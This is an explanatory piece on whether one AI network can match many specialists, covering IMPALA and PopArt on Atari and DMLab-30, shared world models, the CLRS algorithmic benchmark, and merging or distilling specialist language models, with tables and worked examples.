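Unlike imitation, reinforcement learning doesn't limit an agent to the skill of its demonstrators, and DeepMind had tried it on many tasks at once four years before Gato. *IMPALA* (2018) introduced a system that collects experience from many copies of an environment in parallel, and used it to train both specialists and generalists. With the same algorithm, the generalist did better than the specialists on one set of tasks and much worse on another.

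The first set, DMLab-30, contains 30 tasks in DeepMind Lab, including mazes, memory tests, laser tag and written instructions. Scores are percentages of human performance, with each task capped at 100% so that one easy game can't dominate the average. Thirty specialists averaged 44.5%, while one network trained on all 30 tasks averaged 46.5%, 2 points higher. When the developers let the training settings adjust themselves during the run, the generalist reached 49.4%. Training on many tasks improved scores on the language and laser tag tasks. There was no sign that it lowered performance overall, though the specialists might have done better with settings tuned for each task, since the developers chose one group of settings for all 30.

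On the second set, 57 Atari games, the specialists averaged 957.6% of human performance and the generalist 176.9%. Each specialist trained on 200 million frames of its game, and the generalist had the same amount per game, or 11.4 billion frames in total. The generalist also had self-adjusting settings, an advantage the specialists lacked. Scores have no cap, so a few enormous ones can dominate these averages. The generalist's median of 59.7% is more informative, because it means the network was well below human level in at least half the games.

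The two results suggest that similarity between tasks matters more than their number. DMLab-30 tasks demand different skills, but they all use a first-person camera and obey the same physics. What a network learns about moving through one maze helps it in another, but learning to steer a spaceship in one Atari game may not help it in the next. Even so, the Atari figure overstated how much diversity hurt performance, because the training method gave some games far more weight than others.

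### PopArt and the problem of unequal rewards

Hessel, Soyer and colleagues (2018), in *Multi-task Deep Reinforcement Learning with PopArt*, traced much of the generalist's trouble to the size of the rewards. In the algorithm they used, the change to the network's action choices after each move is proportional to

$$(G - v)\,\nabla \log \pi(a \mid s)$$

Here $\pi(a \mid s)$ is the probability that the agent chooses action $a$ in situation $s$, and the gradient $\nabla$ gives the change in the weights that would make that action more likely. $G$ is the total reward that followed, with later rewards counting for less, and $v$ is the total the network predicted. If the outcome was better than predicted, training makes the action more likely.

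The problem is that games score on different scales. Suppose the network predicts 2,000 points in one game and gets 2,500, then predicts 10 in another and gets 15. The errors are 500 and 5, so with gradients of similar size the first game moves the shared weights 100 times as far. These numbers are invented, but the real differences were as large. The running average of returns exceeded 2,500 in Crazy Climber and never passed 15 in Bowling.

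Developers usually dealt with this by clipping, which means cutting every reward down to a fixed maximum size. But clipping changes the goal, because the agent learns to score often even when one difficult move would be worth more than many easy ones. It also leaves differences in how often games give rewards, and these differences change as the agent improves.

PopArt instead keeps a running mean $\mu_i$ and standard deviation $\sigma_i$ of the returns in each game $i$. The training error becomes

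$$\frac{G - \mu_i}{\sigma_i} - n_i$$

where $n_i$ is the network's prediction on the rescaled measure. An unusually good result then has a similar influence whether the game counts in tens or thousands.

Whenever $\mu_i$ or $\sigma_i$ changes, the same $n_i$ stands for a different number of points, so PopArt corrects the last layer of the network at the same moment to keep the prediction in points the same. For example, if the mean is 50, the standard deviation is 10 and the rescaled prediction is 2, the network is predicting 70 points. If the mean then rises to 60 and the standard deviation to 20, PopArt changes the rescaled prediction to 0.5, and the network still predicts 70.

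The median scores across the 57 games, as percentages of human performance, show how much this mattered.

| Method | Clipped rewards | Original rewards |
|---|---|---|
| IMPALA | 59.7 | 0.3 |
| IMPALA with PopArt | 110.7 | 107.0 |

With the original rewards, the older method learned nothing in at least half the games. PopArt raised the median score above human level with either kind of reward, and Hessel and colleagues believed this was the first time a single agent had achieved such a median across all 57 games. PopArt needs extra outputs, one for each game, so they also tested whether the added capacity explained the gain. A network with the extra outputs but no rescaling did slightly worse than the original.

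Later in 2018, the same basic network nearly doubled its earlier score of 59.7%. It had enough capacity to play much better, but the updates from some games had been overwhelming those from the rest. The theory of conflicting gradients concerns the direction in which tasks push the weights, but here the relative strength of those pushes was at least as important. A forecaster who saw only the score from early 2018 might have concluded that one network lacked the capacity for 57 games.

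The size of the remaining gap depends on which specialists the generalist is compared with. PopArt's generalist beat a collection of 57 DQN agents, an older design with a separate network for each game, while processing the same total number of frames. It was still far behind Reactor, a stronger specialist method whose agents had a median score of 187% according to *IMPALA*. The equal frame count also leaves out tuning. Hessel and colleagues trained 24 copies of the generalist with different settings but counted the frames for only one. All 24 would have used up to about 270 billion frames, compared with 11 billion for one.

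On DMLab-30, PopArt raised the generalist's score from 58.4% to 72.8%. Both figures are well above the specialists' 44.5%, but the generalists had a wider choice of movements, which some of the tasks require. The comparison included no specialists with the same movements, so the size of the generalist's lead on equal terms is unknown.

Hessel and colleagues observe that networks trained to predict labels rarely have this problem, because their errors already fall on comparable scales. Gato predicts tokens, so rewards of different sizes can't have distorted its training as they did IMPALA's. Its shortfall on Atari needs another explanation, such as limited capacity or too little practice.

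### One world model for 26 games

Several later generalists learned Atari from recordings, as Gato had. The Multi-Game Decision Transformer, from 2022, had up to 200 million parameters and needed either hundreds of millions of data points or human guidance. In 2024, the Jack of All Trades agent reached 14.1% of expert scores, less than half of Gato's figure, though on a slightly different set of games.

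*Probing the Impact of Scale on Data-Efficient, Generalist Transformer World Models* (Kim, 2026) examined the effect of sharing one network across games when data are scarce. Each of 26 Atari games supplied only 100,000 actions, or about two hours of play. The networks are world models, which predict a game's next image and reward from what has happened so far. An agent can practise inside the model instead of the real game.

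Kim trained an expert for each game and recorded it playing with a mix of its own moves and random ones. The share of random moves fell from 100% at the start to 40% after 1,000 steps, 20% after 10,000 and almost zero at the end. This mix provided examples of what follows a mistake, which perfect play would lack, and of the later stages of a game, which random play would never reach. A separate network compressed each image into 512 numbers for the world model. All the world models used the same compressor, which had trained on all 26 games, so the comparison doesn't include any penalty for learning to represent many games' images at once.

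The single-game models ranged from 2 to 96 layers, or about 6 million to 300 million parameters. Adding layers improved predictions in 12 games and made little difference in six, where a small model was already good enough. In another six games, including Breakout and Ms. Pac-Man, larger models got worse. They overfit, which means they could match their training recordings almost perfectly but predicted unfamiliar play less well. In the last two games, Pong and Q*bert, predictions got worse at intermediate sizes and then improved again in the largest model.

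Kim then trained models that each covered all 26 games. When a shared model and a single-game model both had 24 layers of the same width, the single-game model predicted its own game better in each of the four games shown. This is the clearest evidence since Gato's Atari comparison that sharing a model across games carries a penalty at a fixed size. It is cleaner than Gato's comparison in one respect, because both models learned to predict the same recordings.

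But the shared model benefited more reliably from being made larger. Once it was large enough to fit its training data, further increases in size improved its predictions or left them about the same in all 26 games, including those where large single-game models had overfitted. The developer of a shared model could therefore make it bigger without having to find the right size for each game, as a developer of single-game models would.

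A small follow-up experiment suggests why. Kim held the total data at 100,000 frames and replaced half of the frames from the game Amidar with frames from Assault, a shooting game. With Amidar alone, predictions for Amidar began to get worse between 12 and 24 layers. With the mixture, they kept improving up to 48 layers, despite half as much Amidar data. Mixing in Gopher, another game in which large models overfit, had a weaker effect. It seems that variety can make a model less likely to memorise and more likely to learn general patterns, but the evidence comes from only two pairs of games, and Kim calls the result preliminary.

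Forecasters need to know how large a shared model must be to match single-game models. The largest shared model had about 1.2 billion parameters. A 24-layer single-game model has about 75 million, judging by the sizes given for shallower and deeper ones, so the shared model was about 16 times as large. Kim still concludes that the specialists had the lowest prediction errors and that scale had not definitively overcome negative transfer. The extra size was apparently not enough to close the gap in every game.

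The penalty may be less severe than it sounds, because 26 single-game models of that size would have almost 2 billion parameters in total, more than the shared model had. A fairer test of whether sharing wastes capacity would use a shared model with at least 2 billion parameters and compare it with the best single-game model for each game, since an oversized specialist that has overfitted would make the generalist look better than it is.

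The study also did not produce a generalist agent. Kim trained agents inside the best single-game models, and the median agent scored 77% of the way from random play to the expert. No agent was trained inside the shared model, so the study measures how well one network can predict 26 games, not how well it can play them. Prediction errors do seem to affect play. Kim compared agents trained in better and worse world models in four games, and in three of them the better model produced a significantly better agent.

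### When adding tasks makes a generalist fail

Results from a small generalist can be a misleading guide to how a larger one will perform. In AutoMate, a system for robotic assembly, a single model that combined 10 or 20 assembly specialists succeeded nearly 80% of the time, but with more than 40, success fell to about 20%. A developer who stopped at 20 could easily have concluded that adding assemblies barely affected performance.

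The fall could have come from the method, from limited capacity or from greater variety among the parts. Limited capacity seems less likely, because it would more naturally produce a gradual decline, starting with the rarest or most demanding assemblies. A collapse this large looks more like a failure of the training process. On Atari, for example, IMPALA's median score was close to zero with the original rewards, and PopArt fixed this without a bigger network. Greater variety is also a plausible cause, because one network did much better on 30 DeepMind Lab tasks than on 57 Atari games.

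Further experiments could distinguish these explanations. If a larger network got back to 80%, capacity was the problem. If performance didn't fall with 40 assemblies whose parts were very similar, the variety of parts was the problem. If neither change helped but training the same network differently did, the training method was the problem. Until someone runs such tests, the drop from 80% to 20% is good evidence that one way of building a generalist stopped working well somewhere above 20 assemblies, but much weaker evidence that 40 assemblies are too many for one network.

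## Can one network learn to run many different algorithms?

Algorithms are a cleaner test of shared networks than games or robots. Researchers know every step of the correct procedure, can generate as many examples as they like, and can count the steps that two procedures share. Nobody can say exactly what two Atari games have in common, so experiments with games and robots seldom show why a shared network did worse than specialists. In 2022, a team led from DeepMind trained one small network to run 30 textbook algorithms about as well, on average, as 30 separately trained networks. In a later experiment with 12 of those algorithms, joint training slightly reduced average performance, but results were much worse on two algorithms and much better on another.

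### Thirty algorithms written as graphs

An algorithm is a fixed procedure for solving one type of problem, such as sorting a list. In neural algorithmic reasoning, researchers train a network to carry out such a procedure step by step. They do this to study how networks learn procedures and perhaps, later, to discover new ones, since ordinary code would already run the known ones without mistakes.

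Veličković, Puigdomènech Badia and colleagues (2022) introduced CLRS-30, the field's standard test, in *The CLRS Algorithmic Reasoning Benchmark*. It is named after Cormen, Leiserson, Rivest and Stein, who wrote the textbook *Introduction to Algorithms*. The researchers found 94 algorithms and data structures in the book and kept 30. Twelve work on graphs (nodes joined by edges, like towns joined by roads), four sort lists, and the rest cover searching, scheduling, text matching, geometry and a few other kinds of problem. They left out problems that are too hard to solve exactly at large sizes, problems whose answers are numbers, and algorithms that need extra memory, such as merge sort.

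The CLRS-30 benchmark turns every problem into a graph, even sorting. To sort the list 5, 2, 4, 3, 1, insertion sort works from left to right and slots each number into place among those before it, giving 2 5 4 3 1, then 2 4 5 3 1, then 2 3 4 5 1 and finally 1 2 3 4 5. In the graph, each number is a node, and the network predicts which node should come just before it in the sorted list. The correct output points 5 to 4, 4 to 3, 3 to 2, 2 to 1, and 1 to itself.

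The training data also include the intermediate steps, called hints. For insertion sort, these record the order of the list after each step, which number is being moved, and where it goes. All sorting algorithms give the same answer for the same list, so only the hints distinguish one from another. During a test, the network has to predict each hint and use its own prediction as input for the next step.

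Veličković and colleagues trained networks on problems with up to 16 nodes and tested them on problems with 64 (20 and 80 for text matching). A network that has learned the procedure should also work on larger problems, while one that has learned patterns specific to small problems probably won't. The design that did best on small problems scored over 90% on nearly all the algorithms, but its average fell to 45% on the large ones. The best design on large problems averaged 51%.

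### A shared processor

The generalist network in *A Generalist Neural Algorithmic Learner* (Ibarz, Kurin and colleagues, 2022) has three parts. An encoder turns the inputs and current hints into lists of 128 numbers, with one list for each node, one for each edge and one for the whole graph. A processor performs one step of computation on these lists. A decoder converts the result into the next hint or the final answer. Each of the 30 algorithms has its own very simple encoder and decoder, but they all share the same processor.

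The processor is a graph neural network, in which every node receives messages from the others. For node $i$ at step $t$,

$$m_i^{(t)} = \max_{1 \le j \le n} f_m\!\left(z_i^{(t)}, z_j^{(t)}, e_{ij}^{(t)}, g^{(t)}\right), \qquad h_i^{(t)} = f_r\!\left(z_i^{(t)}, m_i^{(t)}\right)$$

$z_i$ combines node $i$'s encoded input with its result from the previous step, $e_{ij}$ describes the edge between $i$ and $j$, and $g$ describes the whole graph. The small network $f_m$ computes the message from $j$ to $i$, the maximum keeps the largest value in each position, and $f_r$ produces node $i$'s new result $h_i$.

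This design suits some algorithms very well. Bellman-Ford finds shortest paths by repeatedly checking whether a node can be reached by a shorter route through one of its neighbours. Suppose two neighbours lie at distances 3 and 5 from the start, and the last edge has length 4 from the first and 1 from the second. The two routes have lengths 7 and 6. If $f_m$ has learned to output minus the route's length, the messages are −7 and −6, and the maximum selects the shorter route. Theoretical work also supports the idea that a network needs fewer examples when its parts match the steps of the algorithm.

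Ibarz and colleagues describe their model as having a single set of weights, but strictly, only the processor's weights are shared across all 30 algorithms. Each algorithm has its own encoder and decoder, so the processor doesn't have to infer which algorithm to run, and adding a 31st would require a new pair.

### Improving the specialists first

Before training the generalist, Ibarz and colleagues improved the method on one algorithm at a time. Some changes made training more like the test. Earlier networks received the correct hints half the time during training, while the new ones always had to rely on their own predictions. The new networks also trained on fresh examples of varying sizes instead of a fixed set, which gave them less opportunity to memorise.

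Other changes kept training stable. An error in a numerical hint can grow at each step until it produces an enormous gradient, so Ibarz and colleagues started the relevant weights at smaller values and capped the size of every update.

The remaining changes built knowledge of algorithms into the network. For sorting, a special decoder pushes the predictions towards a valid ordering, in which each item appears exactly once. A gate makes it easier for the network to leave a node unchanged, since many algorithms alter only a few nodes per step. The processor can also compare three nodes at a time, which helps with algorithms that store information on edges.

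Together these changes raised the average specialist score from 50.8% to 74.1%, with the eight types of algorithm weighted equally. Geometry rose from about 73% to 94% and text matching from about 3% to 49%. Sorting was the exception, and on heapsort the new specialist scored 31%, compared with 68% for an older design.

Finding these improvements took skilled human work, which is part of the effort of adding tasks. But most of them helped many algorithms at once, so the developers did not have to repeat the work 30 times.

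### Training on all thirty together

The joint training ran for 10,000 rounds, each with one batch of examples from each of the 30 algorithms and an update after every batch. The generalist therefore trained on 300,000 batches, the same number as the 30 specialists combined, since each specialist had trained on 10,000. By this count, the generalist used about as much compute as all the specialists together and about 30 times as much as any one of them. These figures are rough because batches for different algorithms need different amounts of computation.

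With that budget, the generalist matched the specialists on average and beat them on several algorithms. Its processor used lists of 128 numbers, the same length as each specialist's, so limited capacity can't have been a serious obstacle overall. Ibarz and colleagues chart the generalist's scores on individual algorithms but don't print the numbers.

They also removed their improvements one after another to measure each one's effect. All of them helped the generalist on average, and making the network use its own hints helped most. The final model leaves out the gate, which had clearly helped the specialists but made the generalist worse, so the best design for a specialist isn't always the best for a generalist.

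Some algorithms take many more steps than others, so Ibarz and colleagues cut the long runs into pieces of 16 steps. They did this just to save memory, but average performance also rose significantly, and only Bellman-Ford got worse. The change altered how much the hints counted in training relative to the final answers, and this balance seems to matter when algorithms share a network. PopArt produced a similar improvement on Atari by rebalancing the influence of different games.

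Ibarz and colleagues call their generalist an important milestone. One sceptical response at the time was that it looked overhyped, much like Gato, because DeepMind had released the benchmark in May 2022 and beaten its baselines before the end of the year. This is a fair reason to discount the 23-point gain, since few other groups had tried to improve on those baselines. The objection is weaker against the comparison between joint and separate training, because both used nearly the same improved methods.

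### What "matches on average" hides

The specialists' average depends on which specialists are included. The new specialists averaged 76.0%, with all 30 algorithms weighted equally. Using the best specialist for each algorithm, including the older designs, raises the average to 77.8%, mainly because of heapsort.

Matching the specialist also means little when the specialist fails. On quickselect, which finds, for example, the tenth-smallest number in a list, the new specialist scored 0.5%.

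Even a high score may mean few fully correct answers, because most of the scores count individual predictions. The new specialist for Dijkstra's algorithm, another method for shortest paths, scored 96%. If each of its 64 predictions had an independent 96% chance of being right, all 64 would be right only about 7% of the time. Errors probably cluster, which would make the true figure higher, but the network would still be much less useful than its score suggests to an agent that needed the complete answer.

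Gains on some algorithms can also cancel losses on others. *Efficiently Learning Branching Networks for Multitask Algorithmic Reasoning* (Li, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) gives the numbers needed to check this for the 12 graph algorithms. The team trained an edge transformer, a newer design that had the best published results on the benchmark, on each algorithm separately, on all of them jointly, and in a branching version.

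| Algorithm | What it does | Specialist | Joint | Branching |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Prim | Finds the cheapest edges that connect all nodes | 93.0 | 71.9 | 92.8 |
| Depth-first search | Follows each path to its end before trying another | 65.6 | 51.4 | 42.6 |
| Kruskal | Same goal as Prim | 84.0 | 82.2 | 81.9 |
| Shortest paths without cycles | Finds shortest paths where no route loops back | 97.6 | 96.1 | 99.0 |
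| Breadth-first search | Visits the nearest nodes first | 99.7 | 98.6 | 99.8 |
| Topological sort | Puts prerequisites before what depends on them | 98.7 | 99.0 | 96.2 |
| Bridges | Finds edges whose removal splits the graph | 91.9 | 92.2 | 97.3 |
| Bellman-Ford | Finds shortest paths from one node | 89.9 | 90.3 | 96.7 |
| Dijkstra | Same goal as Bellman-Ford | 91.9 | 93.1 | 98.7 |
| Strongly connected components | Finds groups of nodes that can all reach one another | 65.8 | 69.1 | 63.9 |
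| Articulation points | Finds nodes whose removal splits the graph | 93.0 | 96.4 | 98.1 |
| Floyd-Warshall | Finds shortest paths between all pairs | 61.5 | 76.9 | 82.8 |
| Average of these scores | | 86.1 | 84.8 | 87.5 |

By these scores, joint training lowered the average by 1.3 points. (Li and colleagues report a joint average of 83.6, which would make the drop 2.4 points, but their 12 scores average 84.8.) The joint network did better on seven of the 12 algorithms, including a 15-point gain on Floyd-Warshall, but it lost 21 points on Prim and 14 on depth-first search.

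### Is it enough to learn each algorithm alone?

Ibarz and colleagues concluded from their experiment that a network can learn algorithms together as long as it can learn each one well alone. Their average result fits this, but later results show that it isn't a reliable rule for individual algorithms. After joint training, the edge transformer did much worse on Prim, which it had learned well alone, and much better on Floyd-Warshall, where its score alone had been mediocre. Forecasters therefore can't assume that good specialists for every task guarantee an equally good generalist.

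The losses from joint training evidently depend on the network's design as well as on the mixture of tasks, which is encouraging because developers can change the design. When Li and colleagues repeated the comparison with an older and simpler graph network, joint training left Prim's score almost unchanged (53.8 alone, 54.3 jointly) but lowered Floyd-Warshall's by about 7 points.

The second lesson is that numerical difficulties get worse when algorithms are learned together. A plausible reason is that unstable training in a specialist damages only that specialist, while one bad update to a shared processor can damage all 30 skills. If, for illustration, each algorithm independently had a 2% chance of ruining a training run, the chance that at least one of the 30 would do so would be $1 - 0.98^{30}$, or about 45%. The ablations support this explanation only indirectly, since they show that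 the improvements helped joint training but don't isolate the effect of stability. If the explanation is right, some of the difficulty of building a generalist comes from faults that better training methods can fix.

### Interference and branching networks

Li and colleagues think joint training is hard because different algorithms require different intermediate steps on the same graph. In their example, breadth-first and depth-first search both start at node 1 and visit node 2 next. Breadth-first search then visits node 1's other neighbour, node 3, while depth-first search continues from node 2 to node 4. Across the training graphs, breadth-first search and Bellman-Ford shared 75% of their step labels, but depth-first search shared only 30% with either.

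They describe the resulting interference as unavoidable in a single processor. That seems too strong, because a network with information about which algorithm it is running can, with enough capacity, learn to give different answers for the same graph. It may still learn more slowly, as the theory of conflicting gradients would predict.

Their remedy is a tree-shaped network in which algorithms share the early layers and gradually separate into branches. To choose the branches, they first train one network on all the algorithms. They then use its gradients to estimate how well it would perform on each algorithm if trained on that algorithm with various subsets of the others, which takes much less computation than running all those trainings. The procedure put breadth-first search next to Bellman-Ford and paired Prim with Dijkstra, groupings that a computer scientist might also have chosen.

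The branching network beat the specialists by 1.4 points on average and recovered nearly everything that joint training had lost on Prim, though it did even worse on depth-first search. Training it, including the search for a good tree, took 77.2 GPU hours (hours of work by one graphics processor). That is about 2.5 times the 30.4 hours for all the specialists together, and the ordinary joint network took 19.6. The last layer has ten branches for 12 algorithms, so the model is partly a generalist and partly a collection of specialists.

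Training one network on similar algorithms doesn't always make them easier to learn, either. Prim's and Dijkstra's algorithms work in nearly the same way, yet when Li and colleagues trained one network on both, it needed more examples to reach 1% error than separate networks did. Baxter's theory gives reason to hope that joint training would need fewer examples, and Li and colleagues don't explain why it needed more.

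### Language models on the same algorithms

Language models don't need a separate encoder and decoder for each algorithm, because the problem, the steps and the answer can all be text. *The CLRS-Text Algorithmic Reasoning Language Benchmark* (Markeeva, McLeish and colleagues, 2024) converted all 30 algorithms into text and trained one copy of Gemma 2B, a small Google model, to run them. This model is more of a generalist than the graph network, because the algorithms share all of its weights.

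It did much worse on larger problems. Markeeva and colleagues report that graph networks trained on many algorithms easily handle inputs four times as large as those in training, while the language models "barely extrapolate at all". They suspect that writing an answer one token at a time is a handicap, because a graph network can predict every part of the answer at once. Some of the difference is probably due to scoring, since the text benchmark gives credit only if the whole final answer is correct, a much harsher standard than counting correct predictions node by node. They didn't train any language models on single algorithms, so it's unclear whether learning 30 algorithms together made extrapolation worse.

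Li and colleagues also tested their tree on language models. They added small sets of trainable weights to a pretrained model and let related algorithms share them. On 12 algorithms in text form, average accuracy rose from 69.4% with one set shared by all of them to 73.3% with branches. So interference seems to occur in language models too, at least in small ones with few trainable weights.

A general model can also write code to run an algorithm instead of running it itself. In *Benchmarking ChatGPT on Algorithmic Reasoning*, McLeish, Schwarzschild and Goldstein (2024) gave the CLRS problems to a preview version of GPT-4 that could write and run Python. The model beat the specially trained graph networks on 24 of the algorithms. It did badly on some dynamic programming problems, which are solved by combining solutions to smaller problems, and it sometimes lost marks for using a better method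 than the one requested.

GPT-4 has long been superseded, so the exact scores are mainly of historical interest. The comparison was also uneven, because McLeish and colleagues note that GPT-4 had almost certainly seen these algorithms and their code in training, and that the graph networks needed orders of magnitude less training. But the experiment shows how a generalist can acquire many skills without learning each as a separate procedure. Once a model can write reliable code, it may need no further training to run a new algorithm.

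### How much this says about agents

The model that Ibarz and colleagues call a generalist agent takes no actions in an environment, so it isn't one in the sense used here. It receives a complete description of each problem and is trained on the correct result of every step. An agent that books travel or repairs software has incomplete information, may learn only at the end whether it succeeded, and often has no record of the right intermediate steps.

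The method would also be hard to apply to much larger problems. *SALSA-CLRS* (Minder, Grötschla and colleagues, 2023) points out that CLRS connects every node to every other, which makes memory use and running time grow quickly. A problem with 64 nodes has about 4,000 ordered pairs, and one with 1,000 nodes has about a million. Comparing three nodes at a time involves about 260,000 combinations in the smaller problem and a billion in the larger one.

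The small performance losses from generality measured on CLRS are therefore poor estimates of how much a generalist agent would lose. The experiments are better evidence about what causes such losses. Tasks with completely different procedures can share a small network, but how well they do so depends heavily on the stability of training and the balance between tasks. Real agents would face the same problems with noisier data, and their developers would find it harder to tell which tasks were interfering with each other.

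## Can separately trained specialists be combined into one model?

In joint training, every task changes the same weights during the same run, so one unstable or dominant task can interfere with learning the others. Developers can avoid this by training specialists separately and combining them afterwards. This works well for large language models. In published tests, the best combined models kept over 90% of the improvement from specialised training, and one scored about as high as its specialists. But the specialists in each test were versions of a single base model already trained on very broad data, so the tests don't show how hard it was to make that base model general.

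### Keeping the specialists separate

The simplest way to combine specialists is to leave them unchanged and add a dispatcher, a program that reads each request and passes it to one of them. If the dispatcher always picks the right specialist, the system performs each specialist's tasks as well as that specialist would alone.

A dispatcher that picks the wrong specialist can get much worse results. In *Strong Starts, Simple Recipes*, Chang, Wu and colleagues (2026) worked with five specialists made from one model that handles text and images. The specialist in science and mathematics scored 72.9 on tests in its own field but only 15.9 at locating items on a computer screen, where the screen specialist scored 79.7. Sending 5% of the screen requests to the science specialist would lower the screen score to about 76.5.

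A dispatcher also has trouble with requests that need two kinds of skill, such as reading a chart in a scanned report and then writing a program to check it. Something has to split the work and pass the results along. *Economy of Minds* argues that a society of specialists can do this well enough to outcompete a single agent that holds every tool, and K. Eric Drexler has long expected AI to develop as a collection of services. But somebody would still have to store, run and update every specialist, which is one reason to want a single model.

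### Adding the weights together

Weight merging produces a single model by arithmetic alone. It requires specialists that have the same design and started from the same base model, so that each weight in one has a counterpart in the others. Subtracting the base model's weights from a specialist's gives the changes that specialised training made. The merged model adds these changes back to the base:

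$$\theta_{\text{merged}} = \theta_{\text{base}} + \alpha \sum_{d} \left(\theta_d - \theta_{\text{base}}\right)$$

Here $\theta_d$ stands for the weights of the specialist in field $d$, and $\alpha$ sets how much of each change to keep. *Generalizing Agentic Robotics via Multi-Teacher On-Policy Distillation* (2026) uses this formula to show that two common methods differ only in scale. With $D$ specialists, $\alpha = 1/D$ gives the plain average of their weights, while $\alpha = 1$ adds every change in full, a method called task arithmetic.

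Suppose one weight is 1.0 in the base model, 1.2 in a mathematics specialist and 0.9 in a programming specialist. Averaging the two specialists gives 1.05, because it halves each change from the base model. With ten specialists, it would keep only a tenth of each change. Task arithmetic adds the full changes to the base weight, which gives 1.1. But the merged model uses that weight for every request, so it solves mathematics problems with a weight that is 0.1 lower because of the programming change.

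A more careful method takes account of how much each specialist uses a weight. In *Training-Free On-Policy Distillation*, Yang, Fan and colleagues (2026) looked for the weights that best reproduce each specialist's outputs on the inputs that specialist actually receives. For each layer of the network, the answer is

$$W = W_{\text{base}} + \left(\sum_d \Delta_d G_d\right)\left(\sum_d G_d\right)^{-1}$$

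where $\Delta_d$ is the change specialist $d$ made to the layer and $G_d$ summarises the size and direction of its inputs. With a single weight, $G_d$ is just the average squared input. If that is 9 for the mathematics specialist and 1 for the programming specialist, the merged change in the example is $(9 \times 0.2 - 1 \times 0.1)/10 = 0.17$. The merged weight of 1.17 is close to the one the mathematics specialist needs, and the programming specialist hardly uses it.

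Yang and colleagues applied this to two specialists made from Olmo 3 7B, an open language model with 7 billion parameters. The merge used each specialist's answers to 256 training problems and took a few GPU-hours per specialist. The merged model averaged 61.1% across five mathematics tests and two programming tests, compared with 59.8% for the mathematics specialist and 53.6% for the programming specialist.

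Those averages include each specialist's scores outside its field, so they don't show that merging preserved the specialists' performance within their fields. The merged model scored an average of 1.8 points lower than the relevant specialist on each test, which is the performance it lost by being general. The biggest loss was 5 points on the 2025 edition of AIME, a mathematics competition, or six of 120 answers (30 problems with four attempts at each).

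Merging was probably easier because the two specialists had learned much the same things. The mathematics specialist's reinforcement learning included no programming, yet it raised the score on one programming test from 45.7% to 71.3%. The programming specialist scored 86.0%, so mathematics training alone produced over 60% of the gain that programming training did. Specialists in fields with less in common might be harder to merge.

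The method was also sensitive to its data. A few of the mathematics specialist's answers repeated themselves until they reached the length limit, so they made up a much larger share of the text than of the answers. With them included, the method did no better than task arithmetic on AIME.

### Learning from the specialists' answers

Specialists can also serve as teachers. In the older version of distillation, they attempt a large set of problems, the developer discards the failures, and the student learns to imitate the successful attempts. The robotics study, for example, ran its two specialists through 3,072 planned episodes and kept the 1,947 that succeeded.

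The student learns only from situations the specialists encountered. When it later works alone, a small mistake can put it in a situation that none of the recordings cover, where it may make further mistakes. Researchers call this problem exposure bias. An agent that edits software over 50 steps has many chances to go wrong in this way.

On-policy distillation reduces exposure bias by having the student write the answers. At each step of training, the developer picks a problem, the student attempts it, and the specialist for that field reads the attempt. At every position in the text, the specialist computes how likely it would have been to write each possible next token. Training then moves the student's probabilities towards the specialist's, using this loss:

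$$L = \frac{1}{T}\sum_{t=1}^{T} D_t, \qquad D_t = \sum_{v} p_t(v)\,\ln\frac{p_t(v)}{q_t(v)}$$

Here $T$ is the length of the student's answer in tokens, and training averages $L$ over many problems and answers. At position $t$, the student gives token $v$ the probability $p_t(v)$ and the specialist gives it $q_t(v)$. The quantity $D_t$ is the reverse Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, called "reverse" because the student's probabilities, rather than the specialist's, weight the terms. It is zero when the two models agree and largest when the student gives a high probability to tokens that the specialist would almost never write.

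With two possible tokens, for example, the student might give them probabilities of 0.6 and 0.4 while the specialist gives 0.9 and 0.1. The loss is $0.6\ln(0.6/0.9) + 0.4\ln(0.4/0.1)$, or about 0.31. If training moves the student's probabilities to 0.8 and 0.2, the loss falls to about 0.04.

Reinforcement learning also uses the model's own attempts, but it typically gives one reward for a whole answer. If a 5,000-token proof fails, the reward doesn't indicate which step was wrong. Distillation gives feedback on every token, so the student should need fewer attempts to learn the same thing. However, it requires training the specialists first.

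### Six methods compared

In June 2026, researchers at Xiaomi and Peking University compared these methods in *MOPD* (Ma, Wei and colleagues, 2026), named for multi-teacher on-policy distillation. They fine-tuned Qwen3-30B-A3B, a language model with 30 billion parameters, on broad data and started every method from the resulting model. They then used reinforcement learning to make three specialists, for mathematics, instruction following and software engineering. The rival methods included reinforcement learning on all three fields at once and on one field after another.

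Some fields left more room for improvement than others, so Ma and colleagues rescaled the scores. In each field, the normalised score is

$$\tilde{s} = \frac{s - s_{\text{start}}}{s_{\text{specialist}} - s_{\text{start}}}$$

The normalised score is 0 for the starting model and 1 for the specialist. In software engineering, the starting model repaired 35.8% of the faults in a standard test and the specialist repaired 51.2%, a gain of 15.4 points. The model trained by on-policy distillation repaired 50.4%, a gain of 14.6 points, so its normalised score is 14.6/15.4, or 0.95.

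The table gives the normalised scores for each field and their average. The last column gives the generality cost, calculated from the original scores with the three fields weighted equally.

| Method | Mathematics | Instruction following | Software engineering | Average | Generality cost, in points |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| On-policy distillation | 0.91 | 0.95 | 0.95 | 0.937 | 0.9 |
| Joint reinforcement learning | 0.89 | 0.91 | 0.84 | 0.882 | 1.9 |
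| Task arithmetic | 0.72 | 1.00 | 0.84 | 0.857 | 1.6 |
| Fine-tuning on specialists' answers | 0.81 | 1.01 | 0.65 | 0.824 | 2.3 |
| Sequential reinforcement learning | 0.57 | 0.98 | 0.78 | 0.775 | 2.6 |
| Plain averaging of weights | 0.40 | 0.33 | 0.25 | 0.328 | 10.9 |

On-policy distillation ranks first on both points lost and normalised score, but the order of the other methods depends on which measure is used. Task arithmetic lost fewer points than joint training but has a lower normalised score, because most of its losses were in mathematics. The mathematics specialist had gained only about 9 points, so each point lost lowers the normalised score for that field by about 0.11. In instruction following, where the specialist gained 23.5 points, each point lost lowers the field's score by only 0.04.

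Distillation's lead over joint training is also uncertain. The software test has 500 problems, and each model attempted them once, so a score near 50% has a standard error of about 2 percentage points. The distilled model solved 252 problems and the jointly trained model solved 244. That eight-problem gap accounts for more than half of the difference between 0.937 and 0.882. The comparison is good evidence that separate training followed by distillation does at least as well as joint training, but weaker evidence that it does better.

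Averaging the three specialists did badly because it kept only a third of each one's changes. The averaged model kept about a third of the improvement.

Sequential training had more than one problem. Ma and colleagues trained a model on instruction following first, then mathematics, then software engineering. The mathematics scores fell during the software stage, which looks like forgetting. Forgetting can't explain why software engineering reached only 0.78, because that stage came last. The earlier stages may have made software engineering harder for the model to learn.

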